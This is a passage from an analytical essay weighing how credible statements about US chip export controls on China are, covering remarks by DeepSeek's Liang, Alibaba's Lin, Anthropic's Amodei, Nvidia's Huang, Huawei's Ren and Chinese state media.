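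Lin knew how Alibaba used its chips, so his account of the shortage is good evidence. His 20 per cent figure is a forecast, and it covers only leapfrogging. A Chinese lab could stay six months behind for years without leapfrogging anyone. His remarks could have helped him win a larger share of Alibaba's chips, but they hardly helped Alibaba sell its models or recruit staff. Executives from Tencent and Zhipu reportedly held similar views. Zhipu had listed its shares that week, when a gloomy forecast was especially unwelcome to its investors.

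None of these speakers separated the effect of the controls from that of having less money. Alibaba could have been stretched thin even without the controls, because OpenAI spends more.

### The leaked DeepSeek transcript

On 20 May 2026 Liang answered investors' questions online for almost four hours, and in July a 42-page transcript spread across the Chinese internet. His answers went further than anything he had said in public. Zhang's report for the financial outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes Liang as saying, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources". He attributed differences in talent, models and applications to computing power.

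When Yicai reported this on 23 July, neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the text was genuine. 姚 describes a warning in the transcript that speech-recognition software produced it and AI tidied it up, that it doesn't mark who is speaking, and that some names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 could not find the recording online. But National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, obtained a record of the meeting, and institutions that had invested in DeepSeek told the paper that the content was true.

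DeepSeek's reaction also suggests that the text is at least broadly right. The company told prospective investors in its next funding round that it was suspending the deal for now, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). That makes a staged leak less likely, since few companies would risk billions of dollars to plant a story. The versions in circulation still amount to one source, because Yicai's minutes, the PDF and the translations all go back to the same meeting.

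Liang had several possible motives for blaming a lack of chips. DeepSeek was about to close its first outside funding round, worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and blaming a shortage gives investors a reason to pay for more chips. The backers included a state AI fund, which would like to hear that Chinese hardware deserves support. But Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own money, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* finds his convictions hard to doubt for that reason. The investment shows that he believes in DeepSeek, but he could still have exaggerated how much the lack of chips was holding it back.

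He also told investors things that could have put them off. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies. The minutes also record him saying that even if it spent all its new funding on computing power, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, which he thought used about 800 billion active parameters.

Liang's estimate of the lag is longer than outsiders have measured. In the same month, CAISI's tests put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Liang may have been counting models that American labs had built but not released. His estimate also fits another figure in the minutes, that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the leaders' computing power, though both figures could be wrong. If effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year, a twentyfold gap means a delay of 12 × ln(20) / ln(12.6), or about 14 months.

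His remark about the cost is less convincing. Suppose a model with 800 billion active parameters is trained on 35 trillion tokens, as many as Meituan used for LongCat. Training would take about 1.7 × 10^26 operations (6 × (8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13)). That would cost about $230 million on H100s rented for $2 an hour each and running at 40 per cent of their rated speed. If the final run accounts for a fifth of all development compute, the total is about $1.2 billion, far less than DeepSeek had just raised.

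With Huawei's chips, the calculation comes closer to what Liang said. At September's price, $7.4 billion would buy about 200,000 Ascend 950DTs, with nothing left for buildings or power. Scaling up Cunningham's estimate for a smaller model gives about three months on those chips for the final run and more than a year for the whole project. Those chips would also be well over half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. So the remark makes most sense if DeepSeek can't rent or buy enough Nvidia chips at normal prices. Liang was also guessing at the size of the American models, since their makers don't publish it.

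According to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and had received most of it in the previous two months. If so, it had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before the spring. But CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, said in early 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent company had at least 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the H100, H800 and A100. By rated speed, those add up to about 28,000 H100s.

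SemiAnalysis may have counted too many chips, or the 20,000 may leave out older chips or those that belong to the parent company. DeepSeek also has a reason to undercount. CSIS points out that nobody could legally sell H100s in China, so a lab that admitted to having them would be confessing to a breach of American law. The 20,000 figure is therefore less trustworthy than Liang's general complaint about a shortage.

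Elsewhere in the meeting he qualified that complaint. In the extracts that Momentum Works (2026) translated, he says that Chinese models trail in the later stages of training mainly because Chinese labs have less high-quality labelled data, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He thought the limit was time and "isn't set by money or cards", and he expected Chinese labs to solve most of the problem within a year. This contradicts the claim that compute explains every difference. It also makes the transcript more believable, because someone inventing a simple story about chips would probably have left it out.

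He was more optimistic about Chinese hardware. The minutes describe Huawei's 950 systems as comparable to Nvidia's latest in performance and price, with production capacity as the main constraint. His estimate that four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's is about right for inference but much too generous for training. According to Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026), he also said the American limits had sped up work on alternatives. DeepSeek works closely with Huawei and is designing its own inference chip, so it gains if investors believe him.

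### Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay in favour of the controls on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. He argued that DeepSeek's low costs continued a trend American labs were also following. As CSIS quotes him, "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He thought only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many.

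Anthropic stood to gain in several ways if people agreed. Its Chinese rivals sell cheaper models. While chips are scarce, each one Nvidia sells to China is one an American lab can't buy, as thezvi notes. Nvidia had also lost more than $600 billion in market value that week because investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips. A lab that depends on investors to pay for large clusters had good reason to reassure them.

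Amodei also has first-hand knowledge of training costs. He wrote in the essay that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes DeepSeek's $5.6 million much less surprising. He put DeepSeek's V3 level with American models seven to ten months older, a gap well within the 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI has since found for Chinese models. But his knowledge of DeepSeek's hardware was second-hand. He repeated SemiAnalysis's report of 50,000 Nvidia chips, so his figure is not additional evidence.

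Amodei's view of what China would do without the controls is a judgement about a hypothetical, and running Anthropic gives him no special knowledge of it. His actions are some evidence that he is sincere. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, which reportedly cost it up to a few hundred million dollars in sales. But Anthropic also benefited, because the ban made it harder for Chinese labs to copy Claude's answers. Amodei has kept making the argument since, comparing the sale of AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

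OpenAI competes with the same Chinese labs but has sounded less sure. In March 2025 it asked the White House to keep controls on China while making it easier for other countries to buy American AI. That August, when reporters asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, whether it helped that fewer chips were reaching China, he said, "My instinct is that doesn't work". He thought Chinese companies might build their own factories or find other ways around the controls. His doubts are worth noticing because OpenAI would gain from a Chinese shortage, but he gave no figures to support them. Altman also has a reason to avoid a quarrel with Nvidia, which is an investor in OpenAI.

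### Huang on China's chips

Jensen Huang's claims about China have changed with the setting. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race", then said in a statement hours later that it was "nanoseconds behind America". Careful measurements put the gap at months. The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025) reports that a month later he acknowledged concerns about selling AI chips to China but told reporters he believed restrictions had not slowed its progress. All three claims make China sound hard to stop, which helps the case for selling it chips.

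He defended his position at greatest length in April 2026, in a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the SemiAnalysis analyst of the same surname), who argued for the controls as devil's advocate. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview but was holding it back while others repaired the software flaws it could find. Patel argued that Anthropic built such a model first because American labs had more compute, and that this gave the United States time to prepare. He said China might eventually train one too, but with fewer chips it would do so later and could run fewer copies.

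Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that China had such capacity in abundance. He said China could use cheap energy to run more of its weaker chips and had half the world's AI researchers. He thought it had already passed whatever threshold Patel was worried about. Patel answered that his argument did not depend on there being a threshold, because any additional compute helps a lab train a better model or run more copies of it.

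Some of Huang's evidence was loose. He said Huawei had just had the largest year in its history, but Huawei reported revenue of more than 880 billion yuan for 2025, slightly below its 891 billion in 2020. When asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, he answered, "A ton. Millions." Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 800,000, many with foreign parts. He may have been counting several years together, or dies instead of chips. He is well placed to know about Nvidia's Chinese rivals, but less well placed to know how Anthropic trained Mythos, since Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon.

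China's best models still trail American ones, which is hard to explain if China has the chips, the energy and half the researchers. In July Kimi K3 did less than half as well as the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. If Liang is right about labelled data, it might explain some of the gap, but Huang didn't mention it.

Under pressure, Huang conceded more than he needed to. He said Chinese researchers had come up with clever algorithms "because they're limited in compute". When Patel pointed out that better chips mean more compute, Huang first denied that this was what made them better, then said, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (2026) that the first remark undermines the claim that China already has plenty of compute. He also asks why anyone pays so much for Nvidia's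 chips if older ones wired together would do as well. Huang's concessions deserve more weight than the rest of his case because they help the other side.

Huang had a better answer when Patel asked how Nvidia could both beat Huawei in an open market and be unnecessary to China. He said that buyers without a better choice take the only one they have. That is logical, and the controls would be useless if Huawei could supply everyone who lost access to Nvidia, but at present it can't.

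Huang's main worry was software. Chinese labs publish many of the most popular open models, and if those run best on Huawei's chips, he thinks countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East will buy Huawei's chips too. He said "the day that DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first" would be a horrible outcome for America. Patel doubted that this would lock anyone in to Huawei's chips, since Anthropic already runs its models on three companies' chips. Huang replied that moving a model takes a lot of work, which few buyers in poorer countries would want to do.

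Within two weeks, on 24 April, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 that it had optimised for Huawei's chips, according to Cunningham. The release supports Huang's prediction that Chinese labs would adapt their models to Chinese hardware. It hasn't yet shown that buyers outside China will follow, and they would struggle to while Huawei can't fill its orders at home, but Huang was talking about the next several years. His knowledge of how developers choose chips is probably the most valuable part of his testimony.

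### Huang on smuggling

In May 2025, while Nvidia was lobbying against export restrictions, Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He added that a complete Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody would carry one off in a backpack. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren argue that reports available at the time contradicted him. Singapore was already investigating suspected fraud in shipments of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia's imports of such chips had risen more than thirtyfold in a year.

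The letter is right about Singapore, which is enough to disprove the claim of "no evidence". Its other examples are weaker. Malaysia was building many data centres, which explains some of the imports. The letter also cites Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives, but carrying data to rented chips is remote access, not smuggling. The size of a full system is weak evidence against smuggling, because smugglers can move smaller servers, and the main cases involve servers.

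Huang repeated the claim in November 2025, telling Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" to China. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation, five months earlier. Huang testified in December 2026 that Nvidia stopped because Megaspeed had blocked some inspections of its shipments, according to The Korea Times. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that he told senators he had learned of the government's investigation in 2024 and first suspected diversion "around 2025". He said he could not recall when he found out that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off.

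Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors. He denied it and said that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He says Nvidia still has no proof that Megaspeed did. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether he knew more than he said, but the answer makes little difference to judging his assurances. He was either misleading people or vouching for something he had not been following. In both cases he would probably have said "no diversion" even if it was happening, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

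He also had a personal interest that his listeners didn't know about. He has admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, from late 2024 until early 2026, a period that covers both statements. He did not report it to Nvidia's board or to the government. US officials suspect she was a spy. He says he doesn't believe she was, and he denies giving her sensitive information. Prosecutors have not publicly charged her. He resigned over the affair in November 2026, but the board soon reinstated him under pressure from President Trump. The undisclosed conflict of interest matters more to the dispute over the controls than the rest of the scandal does.

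At the hearing Huang said that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS. Nvidia's conduct suggests that it understood the rules. After the October 2022 rule, it made the A800 by blowing tiny electrical fuses in finished A100s. CSIS reports that the officials who wrote the rule had not known this was possible and had expected a new chip to take years. Nvidia's knowledge of how to comply doesn't prove that Huang knew of smuggling, but it makes his claim about geopolitics harder to accept.

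The most credible part of Jensen Huang's testimony was his admission that smugglers get computers with Nvidia chips into China, because he made it under oath and against Nvidia's interest. Senator Pete Ricketts went too far when he said he didn't believe a single word of the testimony. Huang had earlier declined an invitation in June to testify and offered senators a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*.

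Nvidia also argues that smuggling isn't worthwhile. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. That is a real disadvantage for buyers, but they keep buying them.

### Nvidia's lobbying

Huang's words and actions conflict most clearly over the GAIN AI Act, the 2025 bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. On 3 December 2025 he told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". Around the same time he called the bill detrimental to the United States, and Nvidia lobbied successfully to keep it out of the defence bill. A year later he repeated to senators that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, according to Eastland. Huang said he didn't recall his comment and didn't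 know the bill's details.

A company can support a goal but oppose a law that enforces it, for instance because the law would delay sales that harm no American buyer. Nvidia's opposition is still better evidence of its interests than the slogan, because it shows that the company expected the law to hurt it in some way.

The lobbying is weaker evidence of how well the controls work. Nvidia's $17.1 billion of Chinese sales in the year to January 2025 was more than 3,000 times the $5 million that Banks mentioned. Lobbying on that scale would make sense even with a small chance of winning back a small part of the market. The same applies to the $25 million that Nvidia gave towards President Trump's White House ballroom. The gift came a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising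 Senate grilling*. The timing makes it reasonable to ask whether the gift influenced the decision, but it doesn't prove that it did.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia's American rival AMD also says tighter controls could speed up China's chip industry. AMD wants to sell to the same customers, so its agreement adds little support for Nvidia's argument.

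Claims about revenue are easier to trust than claims about policy, because misleading investors is illegal, but readers still need to check exactly what they cover. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has dropped to zero. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026), Warren objected that criminal cases over diverted chips undermine this claim. Both can be right, if Huang meant new, legal sales of AI chips and Warren meant the chips that Chinese companies use. Nvidia was also still selling less advanced chips in the region in autumn 2026.

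### Ren Zhengfei's confidence and modesty

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, met Xi Jinping with other Chinese technology executives on 17 February 2025. According to CSIS, he told Xi that recent breakthroughs had eased his earlier worries about the lack of advanced Chinese chips. He added that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the whole chip supply chain by 2028.

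Four months later, he sounded more modest in a front-page interview with People's Daily on 10 June 2025. He said that Huawei's chips were still a generation behind and that the United States had exaggerated the company's achievements. He also said there was no need to worry about chips, because Huawei could join many of them together to get results comparable to the best.

Sounding confident helps Huawei attract state money and persuade Chinese companies to build on Ascend chips. A modest tone gives Washington less reason to tighten the equipment controls, and American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in London when the interview appeared. It also reminds Beijing that Huawei still needs help. Little about Huawei's factories can have changed between February and June, so the difference in tone probably reflects the audience more than the facts.

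Ren had something to lose by misleading Xi, who can check in 2028 whether the target was met. But Chinese breakthroughs may have had less to do with his relief in February than he suggested. Huawei was using stockpiled TSMC dies and Samsung memory, and it still relies partly on foreign memory. The June claim that Huawei's chips were one generation behind also understated Huawei's lag, at least for training. His remark about joining many chips together has held up better, since Meituan appears to have trained LongCat that way.

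### Where opponents agree

Liang, Amodei and Huang want different things from Washington, yet each has said that Chinese labs have too little compute. Liang would benefit if the controls were lifted, but his complaint helps the case for keeping them. Huang's concession directly weakens his own case. Amodei's claim serves his interests, so it adds less evidence, but the other two statements make it hard to dismiss as self-serving.

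In a rough calculation using the invented likelihood ratio of 2.7 from the earlier example, Liang's complaint raises even odds to a probability of 73 per cent. Lin's remark would raise it to 88 per cent if it were independent and of the same quality, but the figure would stay nearer 73 if Lin was only repeating what everyone in the Chinese industry says.

Liang and Huawei also agree that Huawei can't make enough chips. A company that wants customers to commit to its products has some reason to hide a shortage, although long queues can also be good advertising. High prices are further evidence of a shortage.

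Agreement between rivals is weaker evidence when both gain from the claim. Huang and Huawei compete for customers, but both benefit if people think Huawei's chips are formidable, because Huawei sells more of them and Huang can argue that the controls have backfired. Liang and Huang likewise say that the controls sped up Chinese alternatives. Chinese buyers' switch to domestic suppliers suggests they may well be right, but their agreement is poor evidence of how large the effect was.

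| Statement | Setting | Speaker's interest | Independent evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang: chip bans are the problem, not money | Interview, July 2024 | Excuse for a lag; no investors to win over | High prices for chips in China | High |
| Liang: compute is the main gap | Leaked investor meeting, May 2026; unconfirmed by DeepSeek | Raising money, though some remarks could deter investors | Chinese labs trail and lack chips; data also matters | Fairly high |
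| Liang: DeepSeek has the equivalent of 20,000 H-series chips | The same meeting | Hiding any restricted chips | SemiAnalysis's count implies about 28,000 in early 2025 | Low |
| Lin: less than 20 per cent chance of leapfrogging American leaders | Conference, January 2026 | More chips for his team; bad publicity for Alibaba | A lag of several months persists | High on the shortage, moderate on the odds |
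| Amodei: only controls can deny China millions of chips | Essay, January 2025 | Weaker rivals, more chips for Anthropic | Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia; smuggling and renting fill part of the gap | High on training costs, moderate on policy |
| Huang: China has enough chips for a model like Mythos | Podcast debate, April 2026 | Sales to China | Huawei can't fill orders; Chinese models trail in hacking tests | Low |
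| Huang: Chinese researchers are "limited in compute" | The same debate | None; it hurts his case | Chinese labs say the same | High |
| Huang: no evidence of diversion | Remarks to reporters, May 2025 | Sales, and an undisclosed relationship | Singapore was already investigating | Almost none |
| Huang: smugglers get Nvidia chips into China | Sworn testimony, December 2026 | None; it supports tighter rules | Criminal cases and trade records | High |
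| Ren: worries about chips have eased | Meeting with Xi, February 2025 | State support and customers | Output grew, with much foreign memory | Moderate |

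## Reading Chinese officials and state media

On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington limited Chinese companies' ability to rent chips abroad, two Chinese ministries condemned the new rule. Scholars quoted in the state press said the rule would not stop Chinese AI. Beijing reacted to earlier controls in much the same way, so the value of these statements as evidence depends on who is speaking, to whom, and whether they would have said the same thing regardless of the controls' effects.

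### Who speaks with what authority

Miller's *Valedictory* explains that analysts of Chinese politics still use methods developed to study Nazi and Soviet propaganda. These methods assume that leaders control the media and use them as a tool of policy, so an authoritative newspaper is much better evidence of the leaders' aims than of whether its claims are true. Miller also distinguishes the public press from restricted internal publications. Officials and experts air competing views in the internal publications before a decision, and the public press then explains the decision and rallies support for it. Agreement in the public press that the controls are harmless therefore doesn't show that officials privately think so.

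| Speaker | Standing | Best used as evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry spokespersons | State the government's position; formal ministry and government statements rank higher | Declared policy and threats |
| People's Daily editorials and "commentator" articles | Speak for the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee | The leadership's line |
| Zhong Sheng and other People's Daily pen names | Written by groups inside the paper or Party bodies | The line on a particular subject |
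| Xinhua | State news agency | The wording of official statements |
| Yuyuan Tantian | Social-media account tied to the state broadcaster, CCTV | Hints of policy that officials can disown |
| Global Times | Commercial tabloid owned by the publishers of People's Daily | Arguments that Beijing tolerates or likes |
| Yicai, Shine | Commercial outlets under state ownership | Business news and outside opinion |

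*China's Domestic Politics and Editorial Control over Foreign News Coverage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) ranks People's Daily above Xinhua and Global Times. The Central Committee runs People's Daily directly, and the newspaper's editor has the rank of a minister.

The pen names are puns that let insiders identify who is behind a column. "Zhong Sheng" sounds like "voice of China", and *Elite China Reacts to Export Controls* (Zhang and Welch, 2023) treats columns under that name as the leadership's stance on world affairs. China Media Project's *The Repetition Complex* (2025) identifies "Zhong Caiwen", the supposed author of eight optimistic articles on the economy, as writers from the Party's propaganda department and its financial and economic commission. Such columns have had little academic attention, according to a seminar at the Institute of Chinese Studies in Delhi (2025), so the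 ranking rests more on analysts' experience than on any measured record of how well the columns predict policy.

A commentary on the People's Daily website carries less authority than the printed paper's own editorials. For example, the English site ran *Higher walls, stronger innovation* in June 2026 with an illustration credited to Global Times, and the text probably came from there too.

Miller names Global Times as the prime example of a commercial publication of "debatable analytical value". The experts it quotes are even weaker evidence. In September it described Xiang Ligang, whom it quotes regularly, as a veteran observer of telecoms and technology policy, in an article that Sputnik republished as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). In November he appeared as president of the Beijing Institute of Intelligent Era Industry. Neither description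 suggests that he makes policy. The newspaper's editors also choose which experts to call and are unlikely to pick a scholar who thinks the controls are working, so agreement among five experts in one article may reflect a single editor's decision.

But Global Times also prints ministry statements, which have the ministry's authority wherever they appear. Some state-owned outlets also publish news that isn't reassuring. Yicai, which ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes as state-owned, reported on the leaked meeting in which DeepSeek's founder called computing power the biggest gap with the United States.

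### What officials and experts said in November 2026

China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that it "firmly opposes" the US limits on renting remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. At a press briefing the same day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and said it harmed Chinese companies' legitimate rights and interests.

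Global Times quotes Guo as saying that Washington "blatantly interferes" in China's trade, while Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) uses "wantonly interfered". These are two translations of one remark, so the different adverbs don't indicate a change of mood, and the two reports count as one statement.

In these statements, the ministries complained of harm from the controls, but neither claimed that the controls couldn't stop China. In the Global Times report, that claim came from Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, who said the restrictions raise the cost of training AI but can't halt China's progress.

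On 23 November a reporter asked Guo about President Trump's remark that Washington wanted to sell China only less advanced chips, and asked whether Beijing was in talks to buy them. Guo replied that China had already made its position on the controls clear. That reply would be equally consistent with secret talks, no talks or an undecided government. Global Times added Guo's words from 17 November to its short report, which makes an old statement look new.

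The experts were more informative that day. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute predicted that Chinese companies would speed up their move to domestic chips. He estimated that the Nvidia H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for six to 12 months. He said the harder problem would come when labs needed bigger clusters to train their next flagship models, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months.

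Chen's remarks about training deserve more weight than most of what Global Times prints because they go against its usual message. A day earlier, the paper's *Hyping supremacy of US chips is too narcissistic* had called further restrictions "always ineffective" at steering Chinese AI. Chen's account also agrees with the technical evidence that Huawei's chips replace Nvidia's much better in inference than in training. His figure of six to 12 months is only an estimate, and he gave no chip count to support it.

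### Whether the two messages conflict

"Firmly opposes" and "cannot stop" are compatible, because a measure can do harm without being decisive. A lab that pays 30 per cent more for computing power is worse off, but it can still release good models. Chen Hong combines the two messages by saying that the controls raise costs without capping growth.

Chinese officials can also complain of harm without admitting that Chinese AI has slowed down. In June 2026, for example, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian said the controls had "severely harmed" the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). A company whose supplier cancels a contract has suffered that kind of harm even if it finds another supplier the next day.

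Some versions do conflict. Global Times' *Why are American chips ‘no longer safe and reliable’?* (2024), an editorial about the December 2024 controls, predicted that the new measures would severely disrupt global supply chains, but also said that the actual effect of the rule on foreign goods containing American technology would be "close to zero". Both could be true only if the disruption came from other parts of the package, or if foreign suppliers suffered while their Chinese customers were barely affected.

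When Chinese officials and state media say the controls cannot stop China, they usually don't say when China will overcome them. Supporters who hope only to delay China could therefore accept the claim and still support the controls.

Global Times made its fullest case for the claim on 1 December in *Will US export controls ‘slow down’ China’s AI development?*, a reply to Reuters reports of a slowdown. It cited the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3, the 354,200 industrial robots that China installed in 2025 (59 per cent of the world's total), and China's 41 per cent share of downloads of open models from the website Hugging Face. The robots show that Chinese factories have uses for AI, and the downloads show that Chinese models are popular, but neither figure shows that Chinese labs can get enough chips to train their next models. The success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 is better evidence, although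 DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia hardware. The editorial is right that data and algorithms matter as well as computing power, as DeepSeek's founder has also said.

Beijing expresses firm opposition so often that its opposition to chip controls is almost no evidence of whether they hurt China. This year its spokespersons have used similar language about American tariffs on drones and a ban on DeepSeek in US government offices. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry "firmly opposed" an American advisory on the risks of doing business in China, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. If Beijing objects to measures whether or not they hurt China, the likelihood ratio of an objection is close to 1.

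Analysts can learn more from the rank of a protest than from its wording. An answer at a press briefing, like Guo's, is the lowest form of official protest. A statement in the ministry's name ranks higher, and one from the whole government ranks highest. Before China attacked Vietnam in 1979, its protests came first from local border officials, then from the Foreign Ministry and finally from the government, while People's Daily moved from commentator articles to editorials.

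Guo's answer therefore suggests that Beijing was not yet escalating, but it doesn't show that the rule did little harm. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that President Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Shenzhen in mid-November and expected to meet again in Miami in December. That gave Beijing a reason to respond mildly even if the harm was serious.

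### Audiences and motives

Chinese investors and companies need reassurance when controls tighten. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong, fell 13 per cent in two weeks in November, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Claims that the controls will fail may calm investors and keep up engineers' morale. China Media Project points out that repeated reassurance can have the opposite effect, since people start to wonder why they need to hear it again. Still, repetition isn't a sign of hidden trouble, because state media repeat official messages in good times too.

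Chinese state media also write for Washington. Global Times complained on 22 November that American reports of Chinese labs suffering "withdrawal" from Nvidia chips would give "anti-China hawks" fresh ammunition. Its writers evidently understand that admitting harm would help people who want tighter controls, which gives them a motive to deny it. Other articles also seem aimed at Washington. *China's Chip Boom Defies Export Restrictions* (Liang and Hu, 2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, began with the MATCH Act, which members of Congress had just introduced. In January the state magazine Beijing Review used an American press-release service to distribute *Why U.S. chip policy on China is flawed and unstable* (2026), which called the effort to contain China futile.

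Chinese officials give Washington a different reason to relent when they warn that the controls endanger the trade truce and American companies' sales. Their complaints also create a grievance that Beijing can offer to drop in exchange for concessions. Beijing risks little by arguing both that the controls are pointless and that they are too damaging to the United States, since an American official could accept either argument or both.

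Chinese state media also address third countries. In June 2025 People's Daily (2025) argued that American pressure on other countries not to use Huawei's chips undercut their right to choose their own path in AI. After the November rule, Global Times quoted an analyst who expected it to make digital development in Southeast Asia more expensive. Four of the five countries the rule singles out are in that region, and their governments will influence how well it works.

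Chinese chip buyers are a fourth audience, and for them the message reinforces government orders to buy Chinese chips. CSIS lists "government mandates and prodding" among the reasons Chinese companies replace foreign chips, alongside better Chinese products and fear of new controls. If American chips are unreliable and Chinese ones are good enough, buying from Huawei makes business sense as well as being patriotic.

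Finally, official rhetoric can build support for retaliation before it happens. Wong (2022) analysed more than 10,000 People's Daily articles and argues that before China escalates a foreign dispute, its official rhetoric presents the issue as more important, which wins support for the move and reduces resistance to it. Wong calls the paper extremely preliminary, and chip controls differ from disputes in which countries threaten force, so the finding is more a pattern to watch for than a tested forecast.

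The recent sequence loosely fits that pattern. On 30 November, 13 days after the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, Beijing imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. But those controls apply worldwide, Beijing cited national security as the reason, and the trade truce was due to expire in January. Beijing may be using the controls as leverage in negotiations over the truce, and they may have little to do with rented computing power.

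Threats with legal force are more informative than general ones. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export controls. China's Commerce Ministry answered that anyone who carried out such measures, or helped to, might be breaking Chinese law, the German broadcaster DW reported. Foreign companies in China had to take that threat seriously, and it risked driving some of them away. Beijing's willingness to take that risk shows how much it wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

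### How the line changed from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 state media urged patience when nationalists online wanted the government to stop TSMC's planned $2.87 billion expansion of its Nanjing factory. Xinhua responded with an article that People's Daily and other state outlets promoted. According to Ye's *Chinese state media pushes back on chip nationalism*, Xinhua warned that exaggerating China's progress could breed "misguided confidence" and called for the Chinese industry to integrate fully into the global supply chain.

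The October 2022 controls made that advice hard to follow. In February 2023, after reports that Japan and the Netherlands would join them, a Zhong Sheng column argued that "decoupling" could not halt Chinese innovation and would hurt the United States and its allies. The column still presented global trade as the natural order and Washington as foolish for resisting it.

State-backed Chinese bodies began to warn against American chips in December 2024. The day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, four industry associations, including those for semiconductors and cars, said American chips were no longer safe or reliable and told their members to be careful about buying them. The associations had some grounds for calling the supply unreliable, since Washington had just shown again that it could cut it off. Calling the chips unsafe was a different accusation, because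 it suggested a fault in the chips themselves.

That accusation became a campaign in the summer of 2025. In July the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden ways to track a chip or shut it down remotely. The regulator noted that American legislators wanted tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. People's Daily then demanded convincing proof of security in a commentary. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, the account tied to CCTV, wrote that the H20 was neither advanced, nor environmentally friendly, nor safe, and that consumers could choose not to buy it.

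The regulator published no proof of a backdoor, though its worry about tracking had some basis, given the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's later location software. But Yuyuan Tantian also complained about the chip's speed and electricity use, which have nothing to do with espionage. This gave the impression that it would use any reason to discourage purchases. The campaign is therefore good evidence that Beijing wanted companies to buy fewer H20s, but weak evidence that the chip was dangerous, and it doesn't show that Chinese labs could manage without it. The same limits apply to Beijing's later block on most H200 imports.

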